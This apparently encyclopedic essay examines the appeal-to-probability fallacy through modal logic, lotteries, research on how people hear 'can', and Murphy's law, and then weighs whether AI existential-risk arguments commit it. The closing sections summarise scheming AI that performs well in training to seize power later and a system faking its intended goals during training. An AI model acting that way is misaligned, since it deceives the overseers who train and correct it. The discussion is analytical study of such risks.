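# Appeal to probability: treating what could happen as what will

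## What the fallacy is, and why "can" is heard as "will"

An appeal to probability, or appeal to possibility, is an argument that treats something as true, or as likely, only because it is possible. For example, someone might conclude that a plane will crash because it could, or plan how to spend a lottery jackpot because their ticket could win. The Latin name is *possibiliter ergo probabiliter*, "possibly, therefore probably", and the most familiar statement of this form is Murphy's law, that anything that can go wrong will go wrong. Critics also make this accusation in the debate over existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They say that people worried about this risk describe a catastrophe that could happen and then talk as if it probably would.

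### Three inferences under one name

The two English names already hint at a muddle, since arguing from possibility and arguing from probability are different things. People use the label for three inferences:

- possible to actual: it can happen, so it will;
- possible to likely: it can happen, so it probably will;
- likely to certain: it will probably happen, so it will.

Popular encyclopedias have at some times defined the fallacy as taking something for granted because it is possible, and at others as taking it for granted because it is probable. *Appeal to Possibility*, an entry in Bo Bennett's online catalogue *Logically Fallacious*, covers inferring that something is true or likely because it is possible, but not inferring that it is certain because it is likely. Bennett's main example is Brittany, a student with poor grades who has applied only to Harvard. When a friend doubts the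 plan, Brittany asks whether it is impossible for her to get in. The friend admits that it isn't, and Brittany treats the matter as closed. She never says that Harvard will take her. Instead of asking how likely admission is, she asks only whether it is impossible, a test that a one-in-a-million chance passes as easily as a fifty-fifty chance.

A small lottery shows what goes wrong in each case. Karl Halvor Teigen, a psychologist who has spent much of his career on the language of uncertainty, describes a lottery with 1,000 numbered tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one top prize of $1,000 (*EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, 2025). If the organizers sell every ticket and no ticket can win twice, each ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of the top prize, an 11 in 1,000 chance of winning anything, and an average payout of $2.

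In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one top prize, ticket 417 can win. If that were enough to conclude that it will win, the same reasoning would apply to every other ticket, and one prize would have 1,000 winners. Concluding only that it probably will win does not help much. Each ticket would then have a better than even chance, and the 1,000 chances would add up to more than 500, when they have to add up to 1.

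The same lottery also shows why we can't infer that something is certain because it is likely. Ticket 417 has a 0.999 chance of missing the top prize. If that made it certain to miss, every ticket would be certain to miss, yet one of them wins. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox, after an argument by Henry Kyburg.

Of the three, likely-to-certain is usually the mildest. If the nine o'clock train has a 97% chance of coming, saying that it will come is barely misleading. The rounding starts to matter when the unlikely outcome would be very harmful, or when an argument has many steps. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 35%, but someone who rounds every step up to "will" treats the conclusion as certain.

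### Why possibility fixes no probability

Scholastic logicians rejected the step from possible to actual in the maxim *a posse ad esse non valet consequentia*, "the inference from 'can be' to 'is' does not hold". They accepted the reverse in a companion maxim, *ab esse ad posse valet consequentia*. For example, if it is raining, rain is possible.

Modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, puts both maxims into symbols. Let p stand for any statement, ◇p for "it is possible that p", □p for "it is necessary that p", ¬p for "not p", and → for "if … then". The valid inference is

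p → ◇p

and the invalid one is

◇p → p

Logicians count ◇p ("possibly p") as true when p holds in at least one possible situation. If a coin can land heads or tails and it lands heads, "possibly tails" is true because tails holds in one of the two possible situations, but "tails" is false. This one case refutes the rule ◇p → p, which would have to hold for every p. The converse, p → ◇p, holds as long as the actual situation counts as possible.

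Anyone who insisted on ◇p → p would also have to accept that everything true is necessary, so there would be no difference between what happens and what has to happen. Replacing p with ¬p gives ◇¬p → ¬p, and the contrapositive is p → ¬◇¬p. Since ¬◇¬p ("it is not possible that not p") is equivalent to □p ("it is necessary that p"), it follows that p → □p.

Inferring "probably will" from "can" also fails, because it breaks the rules of probability. *Probabilistic Fallacy*, a page in another online catalogue, Fallacy Files, gives the relevant rules: no probability is below 0, a logical truth has probability 1, and when two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. P(A) is the probability of a claim A, such as "it will rain in Oslo tomorrow". Rain is possible, and so is no rain. If "possible" implied "more likely than not", P(A)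 and P(not A) would both be above 0.5, and their sum would be above 1. But "A or not A" is a logical truth, so the sum is exactly 1.

The inference is still invalid if its conclusion is weakened to say only that anything possible has at least a 1% chance of happening. The 1,000-ticket lottery is a counterexample, because each ticket can win but has a 0.1% chance. The same problem arises for any minimum above zero, because a large enough lottery gives each ticket a smaller chance than that.

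This leaves only the claim that a possible event has a probability above 0. In *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of research on how people express uncertainty, Teigen (2022) suggests reading "possible" as p > 0 and "uncertain" as p < 1. This works for lotteries and dice but fails on a continuous scale. If a pointer stops at random along a one-meter ruler, with no spot favored, each exact point has the same probability. If that probability were some number ε above 0, any collection of more than 1/ε points would have a total probability above 1. So each exact point has probability 0, yet the pointer stops at one of them. Only a stretch of the ruler has a positive probability; the centimeter between 40 and 41, for example, has a chance of 1 in 100.

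Logically Fallacious allows no exceptions to the fallacy: "Possibility alone never justifies probability." That is correct, but the word "alone" is important. People often argue soundly from what can happen to what is likely by adding a premise that links the two, such as that there are many trials or that a known cause is already at work. The fallacy is to leave that premise out, or to write as if the possibility had already established it.

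### Logical, physical and epistemic possibility

"Possible" also has several meanings, and an argument can shift between them unnoticed. Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, and physically possible if it also agrees with the laws of nature. Jumping from Oslo to the moon is logically possible but not physically possible. A fair coin landing heads 100 times in a row is physically possible, with a chance of about 1 in 10^30.

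Something is epistemically possible for a speaker if nothing the speaker knows rules it out. When a coin has landed and a hand still covers it, heads and tails are both epistemically possible for the players, although one of them is already false. Something can be epistemically possible even when it is logically impossible. Someone who has not done the arithmetic may honestly say that 391 could be a prime number, although it is 17 times 23 and so could not be prime in any situation.

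The trouble comes when a speaker defends a claim in one sense but persuades listeners in another. Logical possibility is very easy to establish, since it requires only a story without a contradiction. But a listener who hears "this is possible" usually takes it as a remark about the evidence, something like "we should take this seriously given what we know". In the AI debate, the philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the phrase "mere logical possibility" to object to this kind of move. Epistemic possibility has a different weakness as a premise. The less a person knows about a subject, the more outcomes they cannot rule out, and it would be odd if knowing less made each of those outcomes more likely. Logically Fallacious notes the overlap with the argument from ignorance, which treats a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it.

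### A label with little scholarship behind it

Textbooks have treated the inference as an error for centuries, but the label has little academic backing. Logically Fallacious describes it as a fallacy that people often cite on the internet and adds that "No academic sources could be found." Fallacy Files does not include it among its five probabilistic fallacies, which are the base rate, conjunction, gambler's, hot hand and multiple comparisons fallacies. The same page plausibly suggests that logicians have neglected errors about probability in general because most of them do not study probability theory, and most mathematicians who do study it do not write about fallacies. A critic therefore cannot rely on the label's authority and still has to show that the argument moves from "can" to "will" or "probably will" without supporting that step.

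Spotting the fallacy is harder than it sounds. In *Is this an Appeal to Possibility?*, a forum thread on Bennett's site Logically Fallacious, a reader asks about a passage warning that WhatsApp groups for students and teachers can lead to a flood of messages that annoys and distracts students. One respondent sees no fallacy, because the writer is raising a concern and inviting people to find out how likely it is, perhaps by looking at other schools. For this respondent, the passage would go wrong only if it concluded that the flood of messages will happen. Another respondent assumes an unstated conclusion, that schools should not use WhatsApp, and on that assumption finds an appeal to possibility. They agree about the logic but disagree about what the writer meant readers to conclude, which the word "can" leaves open.

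### What people mean by "can", and what they hear

People also use "can" to explain risks. Teigen recounts a 1999 study he did with Wibecke Brun and a third colleague on the reasons people give for calling mountain climbing or drinking risky. People always mentioned how bad the outcome would be, but they mentioned its probability or frequency in fewer than 10–15% of cases. Instead, they said that you can fall and be killed, or that alcohol can ruin your health. Sentences like these name a harm without giving its likelihood, so the listener has to supply it.

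Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, ran five experiments on which outcomes speakers pick when they say what can happen, and how likely listeners take those outcomes to be. In four of them, participants saw how some feature of a product varied, such as a laptop battery that lasts anywhere from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and then wrote natural sentences about it with "will" or "can". They wrote that the battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours, but that it *can* last 3.5. The pattern was the same for good and bad outcomes. People tended to add "at least" or "about" to their "will" sentences and "up to" to their "can" sentences.

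So speakers use "can" for the top of the range, which is usually rare. In the battery studies that Teigen reviews, participants chose 3.5 hours as the "possible" duration even when as few as 5–10% of the batteries lasted that long. But in their fifth experiment, Teigen and Filkuková found that "can" still suggests to people that the outcome is probable, even though the word means "possible".

The mismatch can occur within one person. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023), in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, describe an earlier study of sea-level rise in which participants looked at a distribution and chose 45 centimeters as a "possible" rise. That value had a frequency of 10%, but the same participants put its chance of occurring at 50%.

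This can easily do harm in climate forecasts, because headlines tend to report the top of the projected range. *It can become 5 °C warmer* (Teigen, Filkuková and Hohle, 2018) reports five experiments with graphs and verbal statements about future warming, sea levels and related matters. Participants again used "can" for the topmost values, whatever their actual probability, and again believed that outcomes that "can" happen had a substantial likelihood. They preferred top values in both Norwegian and English, and with "possible", "could" and "may" as well as "can".

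A more charitable reading of these results is that "the battery can last 3.5 hours" may be short for "up to 3.5 hours". Every battery in the test lasted 3.5 hours or less, so a listener who understood the sentence that way would be right to give it a high probability. The "up to" phrases in the 2013 experiments support this as an account of what speakers mean, but it explains listeners' judgments less well. When Juanchich and colleagues tested it, only a minority of participants read predictions as upper or lower limits, and those who did gave no higher probability estimates than the others.

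The same paper's first experiment also limits the finding. In it, 114 British residents saw charts of battery life and of how much jeans shrink in the wash, and completed a sentence by choosing both the probability phrase and the value. They chose extreme values in only about 15% of their usable sentences. Most chose the value that occurred most often, and they still overestimated its chances. The tendency to choose extreme values therefore seems to depend on particular words, while the overestimation seems more general. Some of the apparent effect of "can" on listeners may come from naming any single value. However, the sentence they completed ("It is … that the battery will last …") did not allow "can", so the experiment does not overturn the earlier results for that word.

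Part of the explanation is probably which outcome a phrase draws attention to. "It is possible" and "it is not certain" can describe the same state of knowledge, but people complete "it is possible, because …" with reasons why the thing would happen, and "it is not certain, because …" with reasons why it would not. Teigen describes an experiment with Brun in which participants advised a patient on a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly all recommended it when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain", even though people took both phrases to mean a chance of about 30–35%. Of those given only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

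Saying "possible" also makes a forecaster seem more accurate. Teigen asked people about two economists. One said it was possible that the oil price would reach $20, and the other said it was not quite certain. Two-thirds thought the economist who said "not quite certain" had the higher probability in mind. Other participants were told that the price did reach $20, and two-thirds of them judged the economist who said "possible" to be more right. A person who says only that something can happen gets credit if it happens, and nobody can show the statement was false if it doesn't.

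Hearing "possible" as "likely" isn't always careless, because people often understate bad news to be kind. Doctors may say that a tumor is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and according to studies that Teigen cites, patients often see through the understatement. They are making a sensible guess about why the doctor raised the subject. The same guess can mislead a listener when the speaker meant "possible" literally or chose the outcome because it was the most dramatic.

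Listeners hear "can" as stronger than it is, and they also seem to hear "will" as weaker than it is. Psychologists who study moral dilemmas routinely tell participants that killing one person *will* save five, and assume that participants treat this as certain. *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* (Shou, Olney and colleagues, 2020) compared that wording with a stated probability of 100%, and participants were less inclined to kill the one person when they read "will". This is indirect evidence about the word's meaning, since it comes from choices in hypothetical cases, but it fits the fifth experiment by Teigen and Filkuková, in which "will" more often meant probable than certain. If listeners hear both words as closer to "probably", the step from "can" to "will" feels much smaller in conversation than it logically is.

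Official vocabularies have not solved this problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, assigns numerical ranges to words such as "likely" (66–100%) and "unlikely" (0–33%). Its list doesn't include "can" and "could", but Teigen points out that its reports use them repeatedly. When rare outcomes are called "unlikely" instead, people tend to disregard them altogether, according to recent work by Juanchich and others that Teigen mentions in the lecture. Adding a number after the word helps less than one would hope, because participants still tend toward extreme values even when they can see the distribution. Some researchers therefore recommend giving the number before the word.

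## Murphy's law, and when what can happen does happen

Murphy's law says that if anything can go wrong, it will. Taken literally, this treats every possible failure as certain, but hardly anyone who repeats it means that. Some mean that a fault will turn up eventually if it gets enough chances. Others mean that something is pushing events toward the bad outcome, or that a careful designer should plan as if the fault will occur. All of these can be sensible, but they depend on premises that the saying leaves out.

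### Where the saying comes from

The usual story begins in 1949 at a desert airfield in California, now Edwards Air Force Base. John Stapp, an Air Force doctor, was riding a rocket sled that braked very hard to test how much sudden deceleration a human body can stand. On one run, all four sensors on the harness recorded nothing because someone had wired them backward. Blake Stilwell's *The Real-Life Murphy and How 'Murphy's Law' Came to Be* reports that Captain Edward Murphy, the engineer responsible for the sensors, said in disgust, "If there's any way these guys can do it wrong, they will." When a reporter later asked Stapp how his team had avoided serious injuries, he supposedly credited Murphy's law.

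Parts of this story are doubtful. World Wide Words' *Murphy's Law* (2003) points out that the participants' accounts conflict and that nobody publicly connected the saying with Captain Murphy until the 1970s. A later article on word origins, also called *Murphy's Law* (2022), says that no researcher has found any record of Stapp's remark to the press. The first certain use of the name in print dates from 1951, when a physicist said he had heard the law from an architect.

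The idea is older than Murphy. In 1862 *The Economist* wrote that lawyers assume "that what can go wrong will go wrong" because they see only the businesses that fail.

### Many trials

In a review of steam shipping from 1877–78, which *Murphy's Law* quotes, Alfred Holt wrote that anything that can go wrong at sea generally does "sooner or later". Those last three words make the claim much more reasonable. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan had already stated the condition explicitly in an 1866 passage of *A Budget of Paradoxes*, writing that "whatever can happen will happen if we make trials enough".

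De Morgan's evidence came from 8,192 sets of coin tosses, each of which ended at the first head. He asked who would undertake to throw tails eight times running. A set has a 1 in 256 chance of starting with at least eight tails, so 8,192 sets should contain about 32 such runs. De Morgan's counts add up to exactly 32, including two runs of fifteen.

The general formula takes only a few steps. Suppose a fault has probability p on each trial. It fails to occur on one trial with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, it fails to occur on all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. So the chance that it occurs at least once is

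1 − (1 − p)^n

If an event has a 0.1% chance of happening in each independent trial, its chance of happening at least once is about 63% over 1,000 trials and about 99% over 5,000. No finite number of trials brings the chance to 100%, so saying the event "will" happen is still rounding up, but the rounding is harmless with enough trials.

The formula applies to the whole series of trials and doesn't make the fault more likely on any particular one. A version from a 1956 Navy safety magazine is consistent with this: "If an aircraft part can be installed incorrectly, someone will install it that way." That is believable when thousands of mechanics fit the part, but it gives a passenger little reason to expect the mistake on today's plane. In 1908, the stage magician Nevil Maskelyne made a stronger claim, that everything that can go wrong will when a magician first performs an effect in public.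 The formula can't support this claim because a first performance is only one trial.

It also requires the trials to be independent, but failures often share a cause. If each of Murphy's four sensors had had a separate 1% chance of reversed wiring, all four would have been wrong only once in 100 million runs. It is much more plausible that one mistake affected all of them. A shared cause makes it more likely that everything fails together, but it can make it less likely that anything fails. If four independent sensors each have a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 4%. If all four follow a single wiring diagram that has a 1% chance of being wrong, and nothing else can go wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1%.

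The chance per trial also must not shrink too quickly. If a yearly risk starts at 1% and halves each year, the chance that the event ever happens is at most 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …, which never exceeds 2%. A constant yearly risk of 1% gives about a 63% chance within a century. If the risk shrinks more slowly, to 1/2% in the second year, 1/3% in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit and the event is bound to happen eventually, but it would take about 10^30 years to reach an even chance. Saying that something will happen "sooner or later" therefore assumes that the risk won't shrink too quickly, and people often reduce a risk once they have noticed it.

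A 1960 forecast by the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow shows how much depends on the probability p. Snow called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years, as the political scientist John Mueller (2018) recalls in *Foreign Affairs*. None did, apart from planned explosions such as tests.

Snow's forecast makes most sense as an argument from many trials, since there were many weapons and people had to handle them every day. But many trials produce near-certainty only if the chance per trial is large enough. Here are the results for several constant yearly chances of a nuclear explosion in war or by accident:

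| Yearly chance | At least one within 10 years | None in the 66 years from 1960 to 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 52% |
| 2% | 18% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 3% |
| 37% | 99% | less than 1 in a trillion |

To be 99% sure of even one explosion, Snow needed a yearly chance of about 37%, which is almost impossible to defend given the historical record. The record is much weaker evidence against a yearly chance of 1%, because at that rate getting through 66 years would take about as much luck as winning a coin toss. Mueller writes that either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated, but this leaves out many possibilities in between. In *Wasn't Attlee wrong?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong about a similar forecast by the British prime minister Clement Attlee, one contributor likewise distinguishes the significant chance of disaster suggested by the Cold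 War's close calls from the near-certainty Attlee predicted.

Mueller's better argument is that Soviet leaders never seriously considered attacking the United States or Western Europe. If that is true, the yearly chance of a deliberate war was tiny all along. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog lists other likely reasons for the peace, including luck, some skillful diplomacy, informal rules between the superpowers and deterrence. These explanations imply very different values of p, and we can't tell which is right from the fact that no war happened.

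Vaguer warnings are harder to test. *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller, 2010) describes how the strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned in the late 1950s of a "world of persistent danger". At the end of the Cold War, Wohlstetter said that the likelihood of a third world war had been "never very large". The two statements are consistent, but many readers of the first must have assumed a higher likelihood. Mueller also quotes a scientist who, in 1974, made a more specific forecast of a deadly nuclear explosion every four or five years. Even at a rate of one every five years, the chance of fifty years without any would be about 1 in 22,000, so we can be fairly confident that this forecast was wrong.

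### A cause at work

Murphy's original complaint was about particular people's careless work and had little to do with large numbers of trials. Someone who reliably misreads a wiring diagram will likely do so the next time, so the argument from "can" to "probably will" doesn't depend on a long series of trials.

Buttered toast is the best-studied example. Many people believe that it usually lands butter side down, and skeptics usually reply that people remember only the bad landings, much as *The Economist*'s lawyers saw only the failed businesses. A BBC television program seemed to confirm this when it tossed buttered bread into the air 300 times and got results statistically indistinguishable from 50/50.

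Toast usually falls by sliding off a table, butter side up. *Tumbling toast, Murphy's Law and the fundamental constants* (Matthews, 1995) analyzes this fall. Gravity makes the slice spin as it tips over the edge. To land butter side up again, it has to turn at least about 270 degrees before it hits the floor. How fast it spins depends on how far its center has moved past the edge when it comes loose. For a 10-centimeter slice and a 75-centimeter table, Matthews calculated that this overhang must exceed about 6% of half the slice's length for the slice to turn that far, but he measured only about 2% for bread and 1.5% for toast. The slice therefore makes only about half a turn and lands butter side down.

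The butter weighs only about 4 grams on a 35-gram slice, too little to affect the spin much. The height of the table matters far more. Matthews found that it would have to be about 3 meters high to give the toast time to turn butter side up again. He also argued, more playfully, that physics limits human-like creatures to about 3 meters in height and their tables to about half that, which is too low to avoid the problem.

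Matthews published no count of landings in this paper, so his conclusion rests on the mechanics and his measurements. It also doesn't apply to toast that a hand knocks off the table at more than about 1.6 meters per second, which has no time to start tumbling and should land butter side up. Tossed bread, sliding toast and toast swiped off the table can all land butter side down, but the probability depends on how the fall starts. It is about a half for the tossed bread, high for the sliding toast and low for toast swiped off at that speed.

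### A rule for planning

Stapp's supposed answer to the reporter suggests a third use of the law, as advice about what to do. In Stilwell's account, Stapp meant that his team assumed the worst case and dealt with possible failures before anyone got hurt. People can follow this advice without believing that the failures will happen.

Expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, shows when the advice is good. Suppose a fault would cost 10,000 and a guard that reliably prevents it costs 10. Without the guard, the expected loss is 10,000p. The guard pays for itself if 10,000p is greater than 10, so if p exceeds 1/1000. A designer who thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance of the fault should buy the guard while fully expecting never to need it. If the guard works only half the time, p has to exceed 1/500. (The calculation treats a loss of 10,000 as exactly 1,000 times as bad as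 a loss of 10. Someone whom the larger loss would ruin might reasonably pay more.)

So the designer only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. Guarding against everything that can go wrong skips that step and can get expensive. If a machine has 500 possible faults, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a cost of 10,000, and guarding against all of them costs 5,000, the guards prevent an expected loss of only 50. Guards can also cause trouble. Holt complained in the 1870s that too many parts were almost as bad as too few, because equipment for rare occasions needed extra care and seldom worked when it was wanted.

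The same problem is more serious in security policy. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), US Vice President Dick Cheney was responding in late 2001 to reports that Pakistani nuclear scientists had been in contact with al-Qaeda. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain.

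Cheney was talking about how to respond to a danger, and he didn't claim that it was probable. A 1% chance of losing a city also justifies great effort. But treating a probability of 0.01 as 1 overstates the expected loss a hundredfold. If the loss would be 10,000, precautions that cost up to 100 are worth it, while the doctrine would justify spending up to 10,000. Mueller's example of the harm this kind of thinking can do is the Iraq war, which the US government presented as a way to keep dangerous weapons from a dangerous regime. Saddam Hussein had shelved his weapons programs years earlier, and the war and its aftermath killed hundreds of thousands of people.

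The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects, more basically, that people can use arguments from mere possibility against every option, including doing nothing. A new vaccine could have a deadly undiscovered side effect, but withholding it could allow an epidemic that kills far more people. If the mere possibility of disaster is enough to rule out an option, we must reject both, even though we have to choose one. The one percent doctrine has the same problem whenever attacking and holding back each carry a 1% risk of catastrophe. To choose between them, we need a reason to think one disaster is more likely or worse than the other.

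Engineers also make the opposite mistake and treat "very unlikely" as "impossible". Driscoll (2010) notes in *Murphy Was an Optimist* that safety-critical systems often have to meet strict limits on failure, such as a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of use. Designers say they must handle all "credible" faults, but they dismiss some faults as not credible even though these occur far more often than the limit allows.

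Personal experience is a poor guide to probabilities this low. Suppose a fault has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring each hour, 1,000 times the limit. An engineer who has watched such systems for 10,000 hours has about a 1% chance of having seen it. Across a fleet that runs for 100 million hours, the fault would occur about 100 times on average. Reading about other people's failures would help, but Driscoll says that designers rarely have time, and that there is little to read because organizations don't like to admit failures.

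Driscoll also blames the simplified models that engineers work with. Someone thinking about a circuit in terms of its components would never list "the diode turns into a capacitor" as a possible fault, because a diode lets current through in one direction and a capacitor stores charge. But a crack through the diode can create a capacitor, and cracks are among the most likely failures of the material.

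## The charge that AI risk arguments slide from possible to likely

The philosopher Luciano Floridi makes this charge in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015). People who fear an artificial superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, sometimes argue that one could develop. Floridi agrees that it could, but calls this a "mere logical possibility". It is also logically possible that a relative you never heard of has just died and left you $10 million, but that is no reason to expect the money.

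### What Floridi's charge depends on

Floridi contrasts "I could be sick tomorrow", said by someone who already feels unwell, with "I could be a butterfly that dreams to be a human being". The first deserves attention because the speaker has a symptom. The symptom provides a linking premise, a further claim that takes an argument from possible to likely. To put the possibility of superintelligence in the same class as the butterfly, Floridi has to show that it has no comparable support.

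His dismissal rests almost entirely on the claim that, on the best science of the day, "we have no idea how we may begin to engineer it", partly because scientists understand so little about the brain. He accepts that humanity would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence did appear, but he finds this no more worrying than the trouble we would be in if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared.

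That claim was reasonable in 2015. Floridi bet that no program would win the gold medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest in imitating human conversation, before July 2018, and none did. But the claim is much harder to defend now. In September 2025, AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* described systems that drafted legal briefs and diagnosed illnesses at expert level, two years after AI had struggled with basic reasoning.

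Engineers built AI systems without first understanding the brain. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that they use fairly simple algorithms to adjust billions of numbers while processing trillions of words, and that they can't tell from the resulting numbers how the system will behave.

A machine doesn't have to think in Floridi's sense to be dangerous, so it wouldn't be enough for him to reply that these systems still don't think. He already held in 2015 that machines were outperforming people at more and more tasks while being "no cleverer than a toaster". The progress since then is the kind of symptom he asked for, and anyone who still wants to dismiss superintelligence as a bare logical possibility needs a different reason. That progress is much weaker evidence about what such a machine would do to people, because a machine can be capable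 without being hostile.

Floridi also attacks an argument that does have a linking premise. Some people infer superintelligence from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He quotes a joke from *The Economist*, which calculated that because the average turkey had grown from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 pounds, turkeys would be as big as humans in 150 years. It is fair to object that growth that looks exponential can level off, but bad extrapolation is a different mistake from an appeal to probability.

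### What "AI is an existential risk" means

The word "risk" can also cause misunderstandings. "AI is an existential risk" can mean that a catastrophe is possible, that its chance is high enough to act on, or that it is likely. Someone who puts the chance at 3% can sincerely mean the second. A critic who hears the third will think the speaker has made an appeal to probability.

The research group AI Impacts ran into this problem in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), where some conclusions are much stronger than others. One argument compares AI to a second species with abilities superior to ours, and its conclusion is that AI "will dominate humans". Another is that AI will speed up the invention of dangerous technologies and spread access to them, but its conclusion is only that AI development "poses an existential risk". A third is based on expert opinion,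 with median estimates of 0.4% to 5%.

One reader commented on AI Impacts' blog that the list of arguments did not distinguish "existential risk is possible" from "is likely". The reader had asked whether each argument made catastrophe likely and often answered no, although an estimate of 5% isn't meant to show that. The reader added that the distinction matters in practice because an unlikely but credible threat calls for hard work, while a near-certain one calls for drastic measures. Grace and Young do recognize the gap at least once, when they object to the argument about dangerous technologies that developing such a technology may not make its use very likely.

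A second ambiguity concerns how bad the outcome would be. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find that people on both sides use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. Joy Buolamwini, a critic of the focus on existential risk, moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence. Yoshua Bengio, who warns about the risk, seems to treat all three adjectives as synonyms. Swoboda and colleagues propose reserving "existential" mainly for human extinction, which is narrower than the usual definition.

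Together, these two ambiguities mean that "existential risk from AI" can refer to anything from a small chance of a terrible accident to the probable end of humanity. A reader can accept the first claim and end up believing the second without anyone having argued for it.

### The reply that the arguments have premises

Defenders can answer the charge by pointing to the steps between "possible" and "likely". Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets these out before criticizing them. Her reconstruction has three steps:

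1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If they build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems want will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

Grace gives reasons for each step. For the first, she mentions that systems which pursue goals are commercially valuable, and that training may produce them even when nobody intends it. For the second, she mentions that nobody knows how to give a system exactly the intended goals, and that most goals give a system a reason to seize control of resources. The reason for the third is that superhuman systems could overpower humanity quickly or accumulate power gradually. Even if these reasons are poor, someone who gives them is not arguing from possibility alone.

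The argument is conditional, so it doesn't show that anyone will build such systems. We also have to multiply the probabilities of its three steps. If "likely" and "probably" mean 80% and "very likely" means 90%, the chance of disaster by this route, given that people build the systems, is about 58%. At 60%, 60% and 80%, it falls to about 29%. A person could therefore accept all three steps as worded and still think, without contradiction, that disaster is unlikely.

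One of Grace's objections to the second step is that a small error in an AI's goals may not be catastrophic. People's values differ, and most of us don't regard a future shaped by somebody else's values as equivalent to extinction. So an argument for catastrophe has to establish that the error left by training will be too large to be safe, and nobody knows how large that is.

Defenders often reply that value is fragile, meaning that if an AI's goals leave out one component, such as a dislike of boredom, the result could be a future that hardly anyone would want. Grace compares this to saying that human faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. But image generators trained on many faces almost never leave out the nose. She guesses that people make mistakes like omitting the dislike of boredom when they write down human values from memory, and that a system learning from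 a lot of data would make smaller ones.

In her objection, she is also claiming only that something may be true, but that is enough to point out gaps, some of which she says can probably be filled. She also says her reassurance would fail if a system understood that it was in training and pretended to have the intended goals, because its real goals could then be almost anything.

### Counting possible goals

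A common way to judge how likely such a system is starts from the number of goals it could have. The general form of this counting argument is that most possible goals would be bad for humans, so a trained system's goals probably will be too. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines a version about "schemers", his term for AI systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later.

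A system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well. If the training rewards collecting gold coins, it has to want gold coins, the reward itself, or something closely related. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for all time and still collect the coins, because doing well now helps it get what it wants later. So more possible schemers than possible non-schemers would score well. The argument's conclusion is that, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

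Carlsmith does not rest his case on this strict version, which he compares to guessing where Bob ate by counting restaurants. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the count is a bad guide, even if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. On this version, there seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming, so without a reason to think training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled".

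Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They first show that the same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that trained networks should almost always memorize their training examples rather than learn general rules. A network that has learned a general rule has to give particular answers to problems it has never seen, while one that has only memorized its examples can give any answers, so there are far more ways to memorize than to generalize.

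Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. If training were equally likely to pick any function that fits the 992 examples, the network would get about one in 20,000 of the other problems right, but networks trained on this task generalize.

Bad networks do exist. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on everything else. The team found many of these, often close to the good network that ordinary training reached, which got 98.5% of its test examples right. Ordinary training could have ended at one of the bad networks, but it didn't.

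Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favor any. The resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the rule gives every event a 50% chance.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a post on LessWrong, illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random straight line drawn across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle.

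- Choosing the line's two endpoints at random on the circle gives 1/3.
- Choosing a random point along a radius, and drawing the line through it at a right angle to the radius, gives 1/2.
- Choosing the line's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4, because the midpoint has to fall within a smaller circle that has a quarter of the area.

Each method treats the possibilities in some set as equally likely, and "at random" doesn't specify which set to use. Similarly, we can't get a probability from "most possible goals are bad" until someone explains how training leads to some goals rather than others.

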